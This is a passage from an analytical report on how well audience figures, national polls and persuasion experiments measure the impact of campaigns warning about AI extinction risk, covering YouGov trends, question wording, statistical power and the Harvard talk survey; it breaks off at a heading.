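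The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that mostly places articles in newspapers, combines surveys with estimates of its audience. Its founder reported that about 22% of people changed their minds about AI as an existential risk after seeing its material, and multiplied this by the estimated audience to conclude that 1.8 million people had done so. He warned that the audience estimates relied mainly on newspaper circulation and might be too high. If only a third of the estimated audience saw the articles, the total would drop to 600,000, even if the 22% were correct.

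Messinger wrote that the 80,000 Hours team tracked views and watch hours but had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what they did. When a reader asked what the videos were for, she replied that the team had not yet worked out an end measure, so it didn't know how much impact it was having. She hoped to settle on one within a quarter or two.

80,000 Hours' next update, *Half-year update*, had no such measure for video. For the job board, it described a survey of 91 employers and counted 181 new placements, but for the video programme it gave a view count and a recommendation from the YouTuber Hank Green. A third video, in early 2026, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and came with a new web page on what viewers could do next. Visits to that page would at least show how many people were interested enough to look for more.

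### Podcasts

Podcast audiences are harder to measure because people listen through many apps. The standard figure is downloads, which counts requests for the audio file, whether or not anyone plays it. Many apps download new episodes automatically. When Apple reduced automatic downloads in 2023, the counts for many shows fell, although there was no reason to think fewer people were listening. Apple and Spotify can show a podcaster how much of an episode people played, but only within their own apps.

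YouTube figures leave out audio listeners. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast in Abramovitch and Chen's ranking, told Abramovitch that he had more engagement from audio than from video. But adding the two audiences would count some people twice.

An error in the share watched also changes total viewer-minutes more when episodes are long. Abramovitch and Chen used a default of 33%, but Trazzi's most popular podcasts averaged only 12%. For a two-hour episode with 100,000 views, 33% gives about 4 million viewer-minutes and 12% gives 1.4 million.

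Abramovitch and Chen also credited the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, with 17 million views. Trazzi found that this was the total for the institute's whole channel, including about 12 million views of three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about 1 million views.

Some podcasters pay YouTube to promote their episodes. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a paid view costs about $0.03 and lasts 15 seconds, which is 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Assuming instead that each of these viewers watched a third of a 90-minute episode, or 30 minutes, would inflate the figure to 1,000 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi suggested spotting paid views by looking for episodes with suspiciously few likes, such as 50 likes on 20,000 views. Abramovitch had no objection to paid views, since the advertising is included in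 the costs, and real viewing data avoids the error.

A list of AI safety channels will also miss much of a book campaign's podcast audience. Abramovitch left out Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews have a large following in the technology industry, because few of his episodes are about AI safety. Chen thought Patel belonged on the list. Authors promoting a book appear on many shows that are mainly about other subjects, where they are most likely to reach people who have never heard the argument.

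### *The AI Doc*

In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, co-director Daniel Roher asks experts about the dangers and benefits of AI. The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $646,020 in its first weekend, according to The Numbers. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825.

*The AI Doc* took less than a tenth as much as *Melania*, a documentary about the president's wife that had opened two months earlier at about $7 million. An analyst quoted by Michigan Public (2026) called *Melania*'s opening more than double the average for a political documentary, which puts the average below about $3.5 million.

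If tickets averaged $12, about 106,000 people saw the film in American cinemas. If they all stayed for the full 104 minutes, they watched for about 184,000 hours, roughly an eighth of the total watch time for 80,000 Hours' first video. They probably paid closer attention than the average YouTube viewer, since they had left home and bought a ticket.

As with the book, some of the early demand for the film came from organised supporters. Eight days before the release, MIRI (2026) asked its community to buy tickets and persuade friends and relatives to do the same, because a strong opening weekend would encourage more cinemas to show the film and keep it running longer. Two MIRI staff members appear in the film, but MIRI did not help produce it. The number of cinemas showing the film was still 786 in its second week, so the opening weekend did not lead to a wider release.

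Most of the film's audience may have come later. It went on sale for home viewing on 14 April and reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, according to When To Stream's *The AI Doc* (2026). In September, the Center for Humane Technology, whose founders appear in the film, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That figure is the number of people with access to these services, most of whom will never watch the film. Netflix publishes hours viewed for individual titles in half-yearly reports, so its figures for the autumn of 2026 should come out in 2027.

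The Center's co-founder Tristan Harris has compared *The AI Doc* to *The Day After*, which more than 100 million people watched on a single night in 1983. When that many people watch a film on one known date, pollsters can compare opinion before and after it. *The AI Doc* reached people gradually over at least six months, through cinemas, rentals and streaming, and was released on Netflix in the same month as Jacob Coxon's resignation.

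Nobody appears to have published a survey of *The AI Doc*'s audience. A cinema exit poll would help little, because it records who came and how much they liked the film. Fortune (2026) reported that audiences gave *Melania* an "A" in one such poll, while critics panned it. About 72% of the audience were 55 or older, and an analyst thought they resembled Donald Trump's supporters. The grade showed that the film pleased people already inclined to like its subject. The audience reviews of *The AI Doc* on Rotten Tomatoes have the same weakness as the star ratings for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

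Box-office figures may miss campus screenings, but these would be a convenient place to question people before and after the film. Researchers would need to hand out the second questionnaire as soon as the film ended. At the screening described in Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), a panel of academics spoke after the film and agreed that it amplified the hype about AI, so answers collected at the end of the evening would also have reflected the panel's criticism.

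## Whether polls moved when the campaigns ran

Unlike viewing figures and ticket sales, national polls can detect a change of opinion among people who only heard about the film or book from others. To measure a change, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question over several years. Our World in Data, a research group that charts long-run trends, says such polling on AI is rare because most surveys cover only a single moment.

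### The longest series

The most useful series comes from the polling company YouGov. YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and adds up those who answer "very" or "somewhat".

YouGov (2023) first asked the question on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. The one-sentence statement about extinction had also come out by the next wave, which YouGov (2023) ran that November. YouGov (2024) repeated the question in March 2024, and YouGov asked it again that winter. YouGov (2025) ran a wave in March 2025 and YouGov (2025) ran another that June, both before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. YouGov (2026) asked the question the following spring, about six and a half months after the book's launch. The last column of the table gives answers to a broader question from the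 same polls.

| Dates | People asked | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | 42% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 34% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 40% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 47% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 46% |

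The table leaves out a 41% figure from early 2026 because that YouGov survey asked 2,177 people about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Placing the figure between the last two rows would suggest a dip in concern about AI that YouGov did not measure.

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, far more than chance would explain. So the two public statements of 2023 did not start a lasting rise, though concern might have fallen faster without them. YouGov's first wave came after the first letter, so the series can't show whether that letter had already raised concern.

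The Pew Research Center's surveys go back further. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and both public statements came out before the August 2023 survey, so the rise could have come from ChatGPT, the statements or the news coverage of either.

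Gallup's polling with Bentley University also suggests that Americans became less worried about AI after 2023. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. Concern has since risen again. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), young adults' concern was still rising in June 2026, and so was worry about job losses.

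### Whether the rise in 2025 was real

Between March and June 2025, YouGov's figure rose from 37% to 43%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, but the margin for the difference between them is larger, because chance may have pushed one figure down and the other up. It isn't as large as 8 points, since both errors are unlikely to be at their worst at once. For two independent samples, the margins combine as

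√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

A 6-point rise only just exceeds that. Because the figures are rounded, 37% and 43% could stand for 37.4% and 42.6%, a rise of only 5.2 points. The table also shows six wave-to-wave changes. If opinion had never moved and the six comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one passing this test by luck.

The next wave makes the rise more believable. Concern averaged 36.5% across the December 2024 and March 2025 waves, and 44% across the June 2025 and April 2026 waves. The 7.5-point difference is larger than the margin of error for comparing two such averages, which is about 4 points, so concern was almost certainly higher in the later pair.

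But most of the rise in concern had happened by 30 June 2025, eleven weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book went on sale. Concern rose only 2 more points between then and April 2026, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so it might have fallen by 3 points or risen by 7. The two survey waves rule out a 10-point jump that lasted until April, but they can't rule out a moderate change. They also would not show a rise in the autumn that had faded by April.

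The *AI 2027* forecast came out in April 2025, and MIRI began asking for preorders of the book in May. Either could have had some effect on the June figure, although both mainly reached people who already followed AI.

### What else changed

The last column of the table suggests a broader cause. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose by 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025, then stayed about level. Concern about extinction followed much the same pattern, and the two had also fallen together in 2024. People's general view of AI probably shaped their answers about extinction, though extinction warnings could conceivably have made people gloomier about AI in general.

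The book's argument depends on AI becoming much more intelligent than people, so YouGov's polling on that question is a more specific test of whether the argument had spread. In March 2025, 60% of Americans thought AI was already more intelligent or was at least somewhat likely to become so. In April 2026 the share was 54%. Concern about extinction rose by 8 points over the same period, so a growing belief that superintelligence is coming doesn't seem to explain the increase.

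Over those thirteen months, YouGov also tracked fifteen more familiar harms. The share of people who were "very concerned" rose most, by 10 points each, for AI's effect on mental health (33% to 43%) and a decline of human oversight in decisions (47% to 57%). The mental health rise fits the view that news events matter most, since stories about chatbots and suicide were widely reported in August 2025. Worry about oversight is closer to what the advocates talk about, though people may have been thinking of software that rejects job applications. The share very concerned about extinction rose by only 4 points, from 14% to 18%.

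Beliefs about jobs shifted even more. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Yet in YouGov's polls, the share who were very or somewhat concerned about AI replacing jobs barely moved, from 77% to 76%. People can evidently become surer that AI will reduce job opportunities without saying they are more concerned about it.

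Another YouGov series shows the risk of reading too much into any one wave. In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. That share fell to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% by April 2026. No obvious event in early 2025 would explain the 17-point drop.

### Liberals and conservatives

The national figures don't show how differently opinion changed among liberals and conservatives. In YouGov's polls, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives stayed at about 45%. The margin of error is wider for groups within a poll than for the whole sample, but even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin on the change would be about 10 points, which is smaller than the 19-point rise.

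If liberals make up about 30% of adults, their rise alone would add nearly 6 points to the national figure. Yet national concern in April 2026 was 45%, no higher than three years earlier. Either much of the liberals' rise came after that poll, during a summer of accidents and the month of Coxon's resignation, or it came earlier and offset a fall in concern among other people.

Other polls give some idea of when the gap opened, though each asked a different question. Clearer Thinking, a site that runs psychological studies, measured Americans' worry about 16 possible problems with AI in October 2025 and found no statistically significant link between politics and overall concern. In YouGov's survey about "a technology" four months later, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported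 that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious". These polls are consistent with a gap that opened mostly in 2026. But Clearer Thinking's average covers many problems besides extinction, so it could have missed an earlier split over extinction.

The split makes it harder to credit the advocates with the rise. Yudkowsky and Soares address everyone, and their argument doesn't depend on liberal views, so if it had persuaded the general public, conservatives should have moved too. It is hard to credit events for the same reason, since everyone could read about the accidents. Something must have made liberals more receptive than conservatives. Party politics is the obvious candidate, because a Republican administration was promoting AI and many technology executives supported that administration.

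Conservatives' average may also have held steady because populist voters and the president's loyal supporters moved in opposite directions. Tech Brew (2025) described a growing disagreement among Republican politicians, with a populist wing at odds with the party's Silicon Valley supporters.

### How the wording sets the level

Two people may quote polls correctly and still disagree about whether most Americans fear extinction or hardly any do, because the polls asked different questions. The table lists five ways of asking about it.

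| What the pollster asked | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans say it could |
| How concerned people are that AI will end the human race | June 2025 | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely AI is to end the human race | April 2023 | 44% say at least somewhat likely |
| Which causes of extinction are most likely, choosing up to three from a list | August 2025 | 16% choose robots or AI |
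| What might cause human extinction, with no suggestions | April 2023 | 12% name AI |

The first result is from a YouGov poll described in *Poll* (2023), a news report by the radio station WIOD. It is so high because people asked whether something "could someday" happen need only agree that it is possible. This effect of wording is also a reason not to compare Quinnipiac University's 73% from September 2026, on AI threatening human survival, with YouGov's 45% from April.

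The second and fourth results come from the same company's panel, only about seven weeks apart. When YouGov (2025) offered a list of eleven possible causes of human extinction, 55% of people chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change. AI came fifth, just behind an asteroid. People who are somewhat concerned about AI can easily name three other causes that seem more likely to kill everyone.

Answers about alien invasion give a sense of how many people will say they are concerned about almost any danger a pollster names. In April 2023, 25% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end the human race. In 2025, when people chose from a list instead, 2% chose aliens. With the same change of format, the figure for nuclear weapons fell from 66% to 55%, and the figure for AI fell from 46% to 16%. A large part of the concern about AI therefore seems to be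 shallow, though not nearly as shallow as the concern about aliens.

#### Testing the question

YouGov revised its first poll after readers criticised it on social media. Just before the question about extinction, that poll had described the open letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more worried. The revised poll, run a week later, mentioned the letter only after the extinction question, asked about eight other causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which one in ten did. In total, 46% were concerned, the same as in the first poll.

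This is reassuring, but YouGov made several changes at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the letter might have lowered concern while a long series of questions about the end of the world raised it. The same poll gave some sign that the questions raised concern. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked about human extinction in general, and 43% were concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. The first figure ought to be at least as high as the second, since nuclear weapons are only one possible cause of extinction, but naming a cause gave people something vivid to worry about.

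Question order could also affect the trend. In March 2025 the extinction question was the tenth that YouGov reported, and in April 2026 it was the thirtieth. By that point in the 2026 poll, people had answered questions about chatbots that encourage self-harm and about AI making decisions on the use of deadly force. Nobody knows how many points this added, if any.

#### Probability and severity

Critics also object that asking "how concerned" people are mixes how likely they think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who gives it one chance in a thousand might be very concerned because it would kill everyone they love, while someone who thinks it likely, but only in 500 years, might not be concerned at all. YouGov's figures from April 2023 show that concern can differ from perceived likelihood. 62% of Americans thought an act of God was a likely cause of extinction,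 but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, 44% thought it likely and 46% were concerned.

A campaign could therefore raise concern without changing anyone's estimate of the odds, for example by making people imagine their children's deaths. Greater concern would not by itself show that Yudkowsky and Soares had succeeded, because they mainly want to convince readers that extinction is likely.

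Questions about likelihood are flawed too, because many don't give a date, and the date greatly affects the answers. In the same poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. Answers also depend on who pollsters ask and which options they offer. In mid-2026, The Argument found that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. YouGov had found 44% among all adult citizens three years earlier, but the difference doesn't show that belief fell.

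Some people may have no settled view and agree with whatever a pollster suggests. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo reported by Android Central (2025), 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Five months later, YouGov found that 54% thought it already had or probably would. Unless many people changed their minds over the winter, some would have given both answers.

### Volunteers and random samples

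YouGov uses an opt-in panel of volunteers who are paid to answer online surveys, rather than a random sample of the population. It weights their answers so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age, sex, race, education and past votes. In March 2025, the most heavily weighted person's answers counted for over a hundred times as much as the least heavily weighted person's. The stated margin of error allows for this uneven weighting, but not for the possibility that people who join online panels differ from other people in ways the weights don't adjust for.

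AI use may be one such difference. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. (This also counts against the idea that using AI makes people less afraid of it, though frequent users tend to be young, and young people were more worried anyway.) If frequent users made up 20% of the country but 30% of the panel, and everyone else were as concerned as people who never use AI, the poll would show about 45% concern when the true figure was 42%.

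Careless answers are a further problem. In 2024 Pew checked an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its own random sample, only 3% agreed. Pew blamed people who click through surveys for the money and tend to answer yes. YouGov's August 2025 poll may include a few such people, since 6% of adults under 30 chose a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of extinction, while nobody over 65 did. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 said that AI extinction concerned them, compared with 30% of over-65s. Careless clicking may have inflated the 60%.

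If these biases stay the same, they raise every wave equally, so they affect the level of concern but not the trend. But YouGov's methods changed slightly. The two 2023 waves in the table covered all adults, while later ones covered only citizens. After March 2024, the company began weighting by votes in the 2024 election. The first wave came from a three-question poll, while later ones came from long surveys. None of these changes looks big enough to explain a ten-point fall, but together they might explain two or three points of it.

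A *probability-based* panel is safer because the pollster recruits its members at random, usually from a list of home addresses, instead of letting people volunteer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked such a panel the same core questions about AI in February–March and June–July 2026, surveying about 1,300 people each time. Both waves came too late to provide a baseline for the book, but they could provide one for most of the events of summer and autumn 2026 if Annenberg asks the same questions again.

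### Who mentions AI unprompted

The best test of awareness is whether people mention AI unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name possible causes of human extinction. In December 2022, 6.9% mentioned AI, and in April 2023, 12.3% did.

The figure rose from 6.9% to 12.3%, an increase of 5.4 percentage points, or growth of 78%. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178%, which is the second figure as a percentage of the first.

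Even that may be too high, because the first sample included both Americans and Dutch people, while the second was entirely American. Suppose half of the first sample was American, and 10% of the Americans but only 3.8% of the Dutch named AI. The average would be 6.9%, but the share of Americans naming AI would have risen only from 10% to 12.3%. Comparing the Americans in the first sample with the second sample would remove this problem.

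The open letter appeared between the two surveys, but in the same period ChatGPT gained an enormous number of users and newspapers wrote about it constantly. If awareness did rise, the letter was one of several possible causes.

Still, an open-ended question like this is better for judging a campaign than YouGov's main one. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing human extinction, but only about one in eight people in the Observatory's sample named AI unprompted. A campaign meant to raise awareness of the danger should move the second figure first. YouGov has also asked an open-ended question about what might cause extinction, and used the answers to draw up its list of nine causes in 2023. Repeating that question twice a year would produce the missing series.

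### Whether AI became a higher priority

Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s to name the most important problem facing the country. The question is useful for measuring public attention because people choose the subject themselves and have to rank it above their other concerns. But an issue tends to show up in the results only once it rivals the economy or immigration, and someone who answers "AI" may be thinking about jobs.

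The Argument's survey in the summer of 2026 asked voters to choose two issues, which gives a newer subject a better chance of being picked than asking for one, and 6% chose AI. A single survey can't show whether AI had become a higher priority since the book. Trippenbach and colleagues expect extinction warnings to raise concern about AI while leaving it a low priority. Concern did rise and priority was low, but testing their claim would require a survey from before September 2025 that asked the same priority question.

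### How large an effect a poll can detect

Even a perfectly worded series would miss the effect of most books. Suppose 500,000 Americans read a book, a generous figure for a serious one, and each becomes 10 percentage points likelier to be concerned about extinction. That makes 50,000 more people concerned. Spread over 260 million adults, the change is

50,000 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.02 percentage points.

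To find out how many people a pollster would have to ask, let *p* be the share who are concerned and *d* the change the pollster hopes to detect, both written as fractions. The number of people needed in each of two waves is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With *p* near one half and a change of 2 points, *n* is about 10,000 people per wave. Detecting a change of 0.02 points, a hundredth of that size, would take ten thousand times as many people, or roughly 100 million per wave, which is well over a third of the country's adults.

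These figures assume a simple random sample. With weights as uneven as YouGov's, detecting a change of 2 points would take about 17,000 people per wave. YouGov usually asks about 1,100, which is enough to reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. To move the national figure that much, a campaign would have to raise the number of concerned adults by 21 million.

Pollsters can improve their chances of detecting a small change without using enormous samples. Rare answers vary less by chance than common ones, so detecting a rise from 6% to 8% in the share who rank AI among their top issues takes only about 2,500 people per wave, a quarter of the number needed to detect a 2-point rise near 50%. Interviewing the same people twice also helps, because most will give the same answer both times, and noise comes only from those who change their minds or answer carelessly. With a correlation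 of 0.8 between each person's two answers, about 2,000 people would be enough to detect a 2-point change in concern.

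## How far a message changes a view, and for how long

National polls can't detect the effect of most books and videos, because too few people see them. To study how a message affects those who do see it, researchers can show it to a few hundred people and ask them the same questions before and after. These *pre/post surveys* are cheap and quick, so much of the direct evidence about AI-risk messages comes from them. They measure how much people's answers changed, but can't show by themselves that the message persuaded anyone.

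### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory ran its first such test in December 2022. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

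People also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. The Observatory counted someone as more aware if they added AI to the list afterwards or moved it higher. Awareness rose in 40% of people on average, and in 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. These figures don't subtract people who moved AI down. If 10% of people had moved AI up at random and another 10% had moved it down, the Observatory would still have counted 10% as more aware. Some people may also have listed AI because they remembered what they had just read or watched, even if it hadn't convinced them.

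In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 to an item, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. How the items ranked depended partly on which question was used. Yudkowsky's article in Time magazine raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, more than any other item, while a Time article by two other writers raised it by about 4. Both articles raised concern by 1.3 points, so only the risk estimates appear to support Soares's view that blunt warnings work. A Fox News video raised the risk estimate by about 8 points but concern by 0.7, the smallest rise in concern of all seven items.

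The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because awareness rose in 52% of those who read or watched the Economist's item and in only about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News. With 50 people per item, two such figures must differ by about 19 points for the gap to be unlikely to arise by chance. The Economist's 22-point lead is just above that threshold, but seven items give 21 pairs to compare, and one or two of those would probably look significant by luck.

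### The Harvard talk

The only published before-and-after figures for the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* itself come from a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values better than other AIs because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

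About 180 people came. Of these, 129 filled in an anonymous survey on arrival and 113 filled in one at the end. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89, 29 gave a higher answer after the event, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer.

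#### The median and the mean

Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The difference comes from how people answered. They chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so "40–60%" became 50% and "60–80%" became 70%. The median, here the 45th of the 89 answers when sorted from lowest to highest, can only be one of the seven midpoints, so the smallest possible increase from 50% is 20 points.

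Suppose nine people answer 12.5, 30, 30, 50, **50**, 70, 70, 87.5 and 87.5. The median is the fifth answer, 50. If one of the two people at 50 moves up one range to 70, the median rises by 20 points to 70, while the mean rises by about 2.

The mean is therefore the better summary of the Harvard figures, though it also has a weakness. A change from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, while a change from 41% to 59% counts as zero. The rise of 6.4 points is also an average over everyone, including the 54 people whose answers did not change. The other 35 went up by about 16 points on average.

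#### Newcomers and experts

At the end, people said how much they had heard about the subject before that day.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The totals imply that the remaining person, who had heard nothing at all, moved up. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern is what one would expect if the arguments themselves had changed people's views, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. If everyone had just been trying to please the speaker, the experts should have gone up as well. But newcomers probably hold their views less firmly, so they may also be the most inclined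 to give the answer they think the speaker wants. The question about familiarity came at the end, so some people may have decided during the talk that they had known less than they thought.

#### The likelihood ratio

Kestin and Soares also give a ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. It uses only the 35 people who changed their answers. If each of them had been equally likely to go up or down, the probability of any particular sequence of 29 rises and 6 falls would be (1/2)³⁵. If each had a 29-in-35 chance of going up, the probability would be (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶. Dividing the second by the first gives

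(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The 29 in 35 chance of an answer going up comes from the data, so it gives the highest possible ratio. Treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible in advance gives a ratio of about 588 to 1, which is still strong evidence that the answers went up more often than down.

The ratio doesn't measure the size of the rises, since 29 tiny rises would give the same figure as 29 enormous ones. It also doesn't help explain them. The theory that people were being polite to Soares also predicts far more rises than falls, and it fits the 29 rises and 6 falls exactly as well as the theory that he convinced them.

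### Faults of the before-and-after design

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper about the survey. Kestin, the paper's other author, interviewed him on stage. The counts are consistent with one another, so there is no reason to doubt them. Kestin and Soares led the paper with the 20-point rise in the median, though an independent team might have led with the 6-point rise in the mean.

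The more serious problems would exist whoever had written it. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour's talk on some other subject. People may change their minds just from thinking about a question for an hour before answering it again.

Another problem is *demand effects*, which occur when respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. Pre/post surveys are prone to them because anyone who sees the same question before and after a message can guess that someone hopes for a different answer. Kestin and Soares accept that the audience may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, and note that anonymous answers reduce this pressure but can't remove it.

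Audiences also select themselves, and even the newcomers in the table had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, his Harvard audience put the risk at 50.5% on average. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to a very similar question was 16.2% and the median was 5%. About 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

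At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who answered the survey before the event did not answer it afterwards. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 was about 4.4 points, instead of the 6.4 found among those who answered both times. For the rise to disappear, the 40 would have had to lower their estimates by 14 points on average, which seems unlikely. But people who leave early or skip a second form are probably less impressed than those who stay.

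Some researchers ask people only once, after the message, how it affected them. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. Afterwards 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. At Harvard, only 33% of people raised their estimates after an hour. It is much easier to tick "more concerned" than to give a higher number than before, so the gap doesn't mean that Wilson's texts were better than Soares's talk.

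In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly used random assignment to test whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no effect. They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts about catastrophic risks and major harms, and simply compared their views before and after reading. Afterwards, these readers had a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the question closest to extinction.

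The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. If the second set drew lower ratings, confidence would seem to fall even among people who had read nothing alarming. The researchers could check this by comparing Doomsday readers with the more than 700 other people who read neutral texts about AI and answered the same two sets of questions. In the paper, they compare the change among Doomsday readers only with zero. The result on society doesn't have this problem, because that question stayed the same.

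### Messages given out at random

Random assignment avoids most of these faults because it makes the people who see a message and the people who don't alike on average, including in how easily they change their minds.

#### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on extinction warnings, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three experiments took place between February and June 2024 and included 10,800 people in total, mostly American. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

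The extinction headlines made people more likely to say that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. This last effect was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 predictions.

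The researchers designed the experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale, but this result did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause present harms by 0.18 points. That is nearly two-thirds of the headlines' effect on beliefs about catastrophe, so the headlines may partly have made people gloomier about AI in general. Whatever they read, people still rated present harms as more likely than extinction.

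A control group is better if it reads something too. If it reads nothing, demand effects remain, because only the people who read the headlines get a hint of what the researchers are interested in.

#### An argument about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey of about 570 Americans that the research group AI Impacts ran in four rounds. The group asked each person how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed them one of eleven short texts, and asked again. Ten of the texts were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh had the same introduction, about how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI could contribute a great deal to making music.

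In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those 21 said they had found the argument fairly compelling. In the main round of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 100 people (20%) raised their estimates and 75 (15%) lowered them. By Kestin and Soares's method, those counts give a likelihood ratio of only about 6 to 1. The average estimate rose by 1.3 points, compared with 6.8 in the Observatory's first test and 6.4 at Harvard.

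The text about music was better at raising people's estimates than two of the real arguments, and people found it more compelling than eight of them. So at least some of the movement in surveys like these has nothing to do with the content of the message. AI Impacts calls its own survey small and scrappy and didn't check it carefully for errors, so the exact rankings don't mean much.

The text that appealed to expert opinion, the argument advocates use most in public, performed worst. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but people had started with an average estimate of 24%. One reader suggested that many of them would therefore have learned that experts were less worried than they were.

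Answers also depended on how people entered them. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, presumably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Initial estimates were lower among those who chose from a set of ranges. A campaign that compares its own survey with someone else's could mistake a difference caused by the answer format for persuasion.

#### Experts who read the arguments

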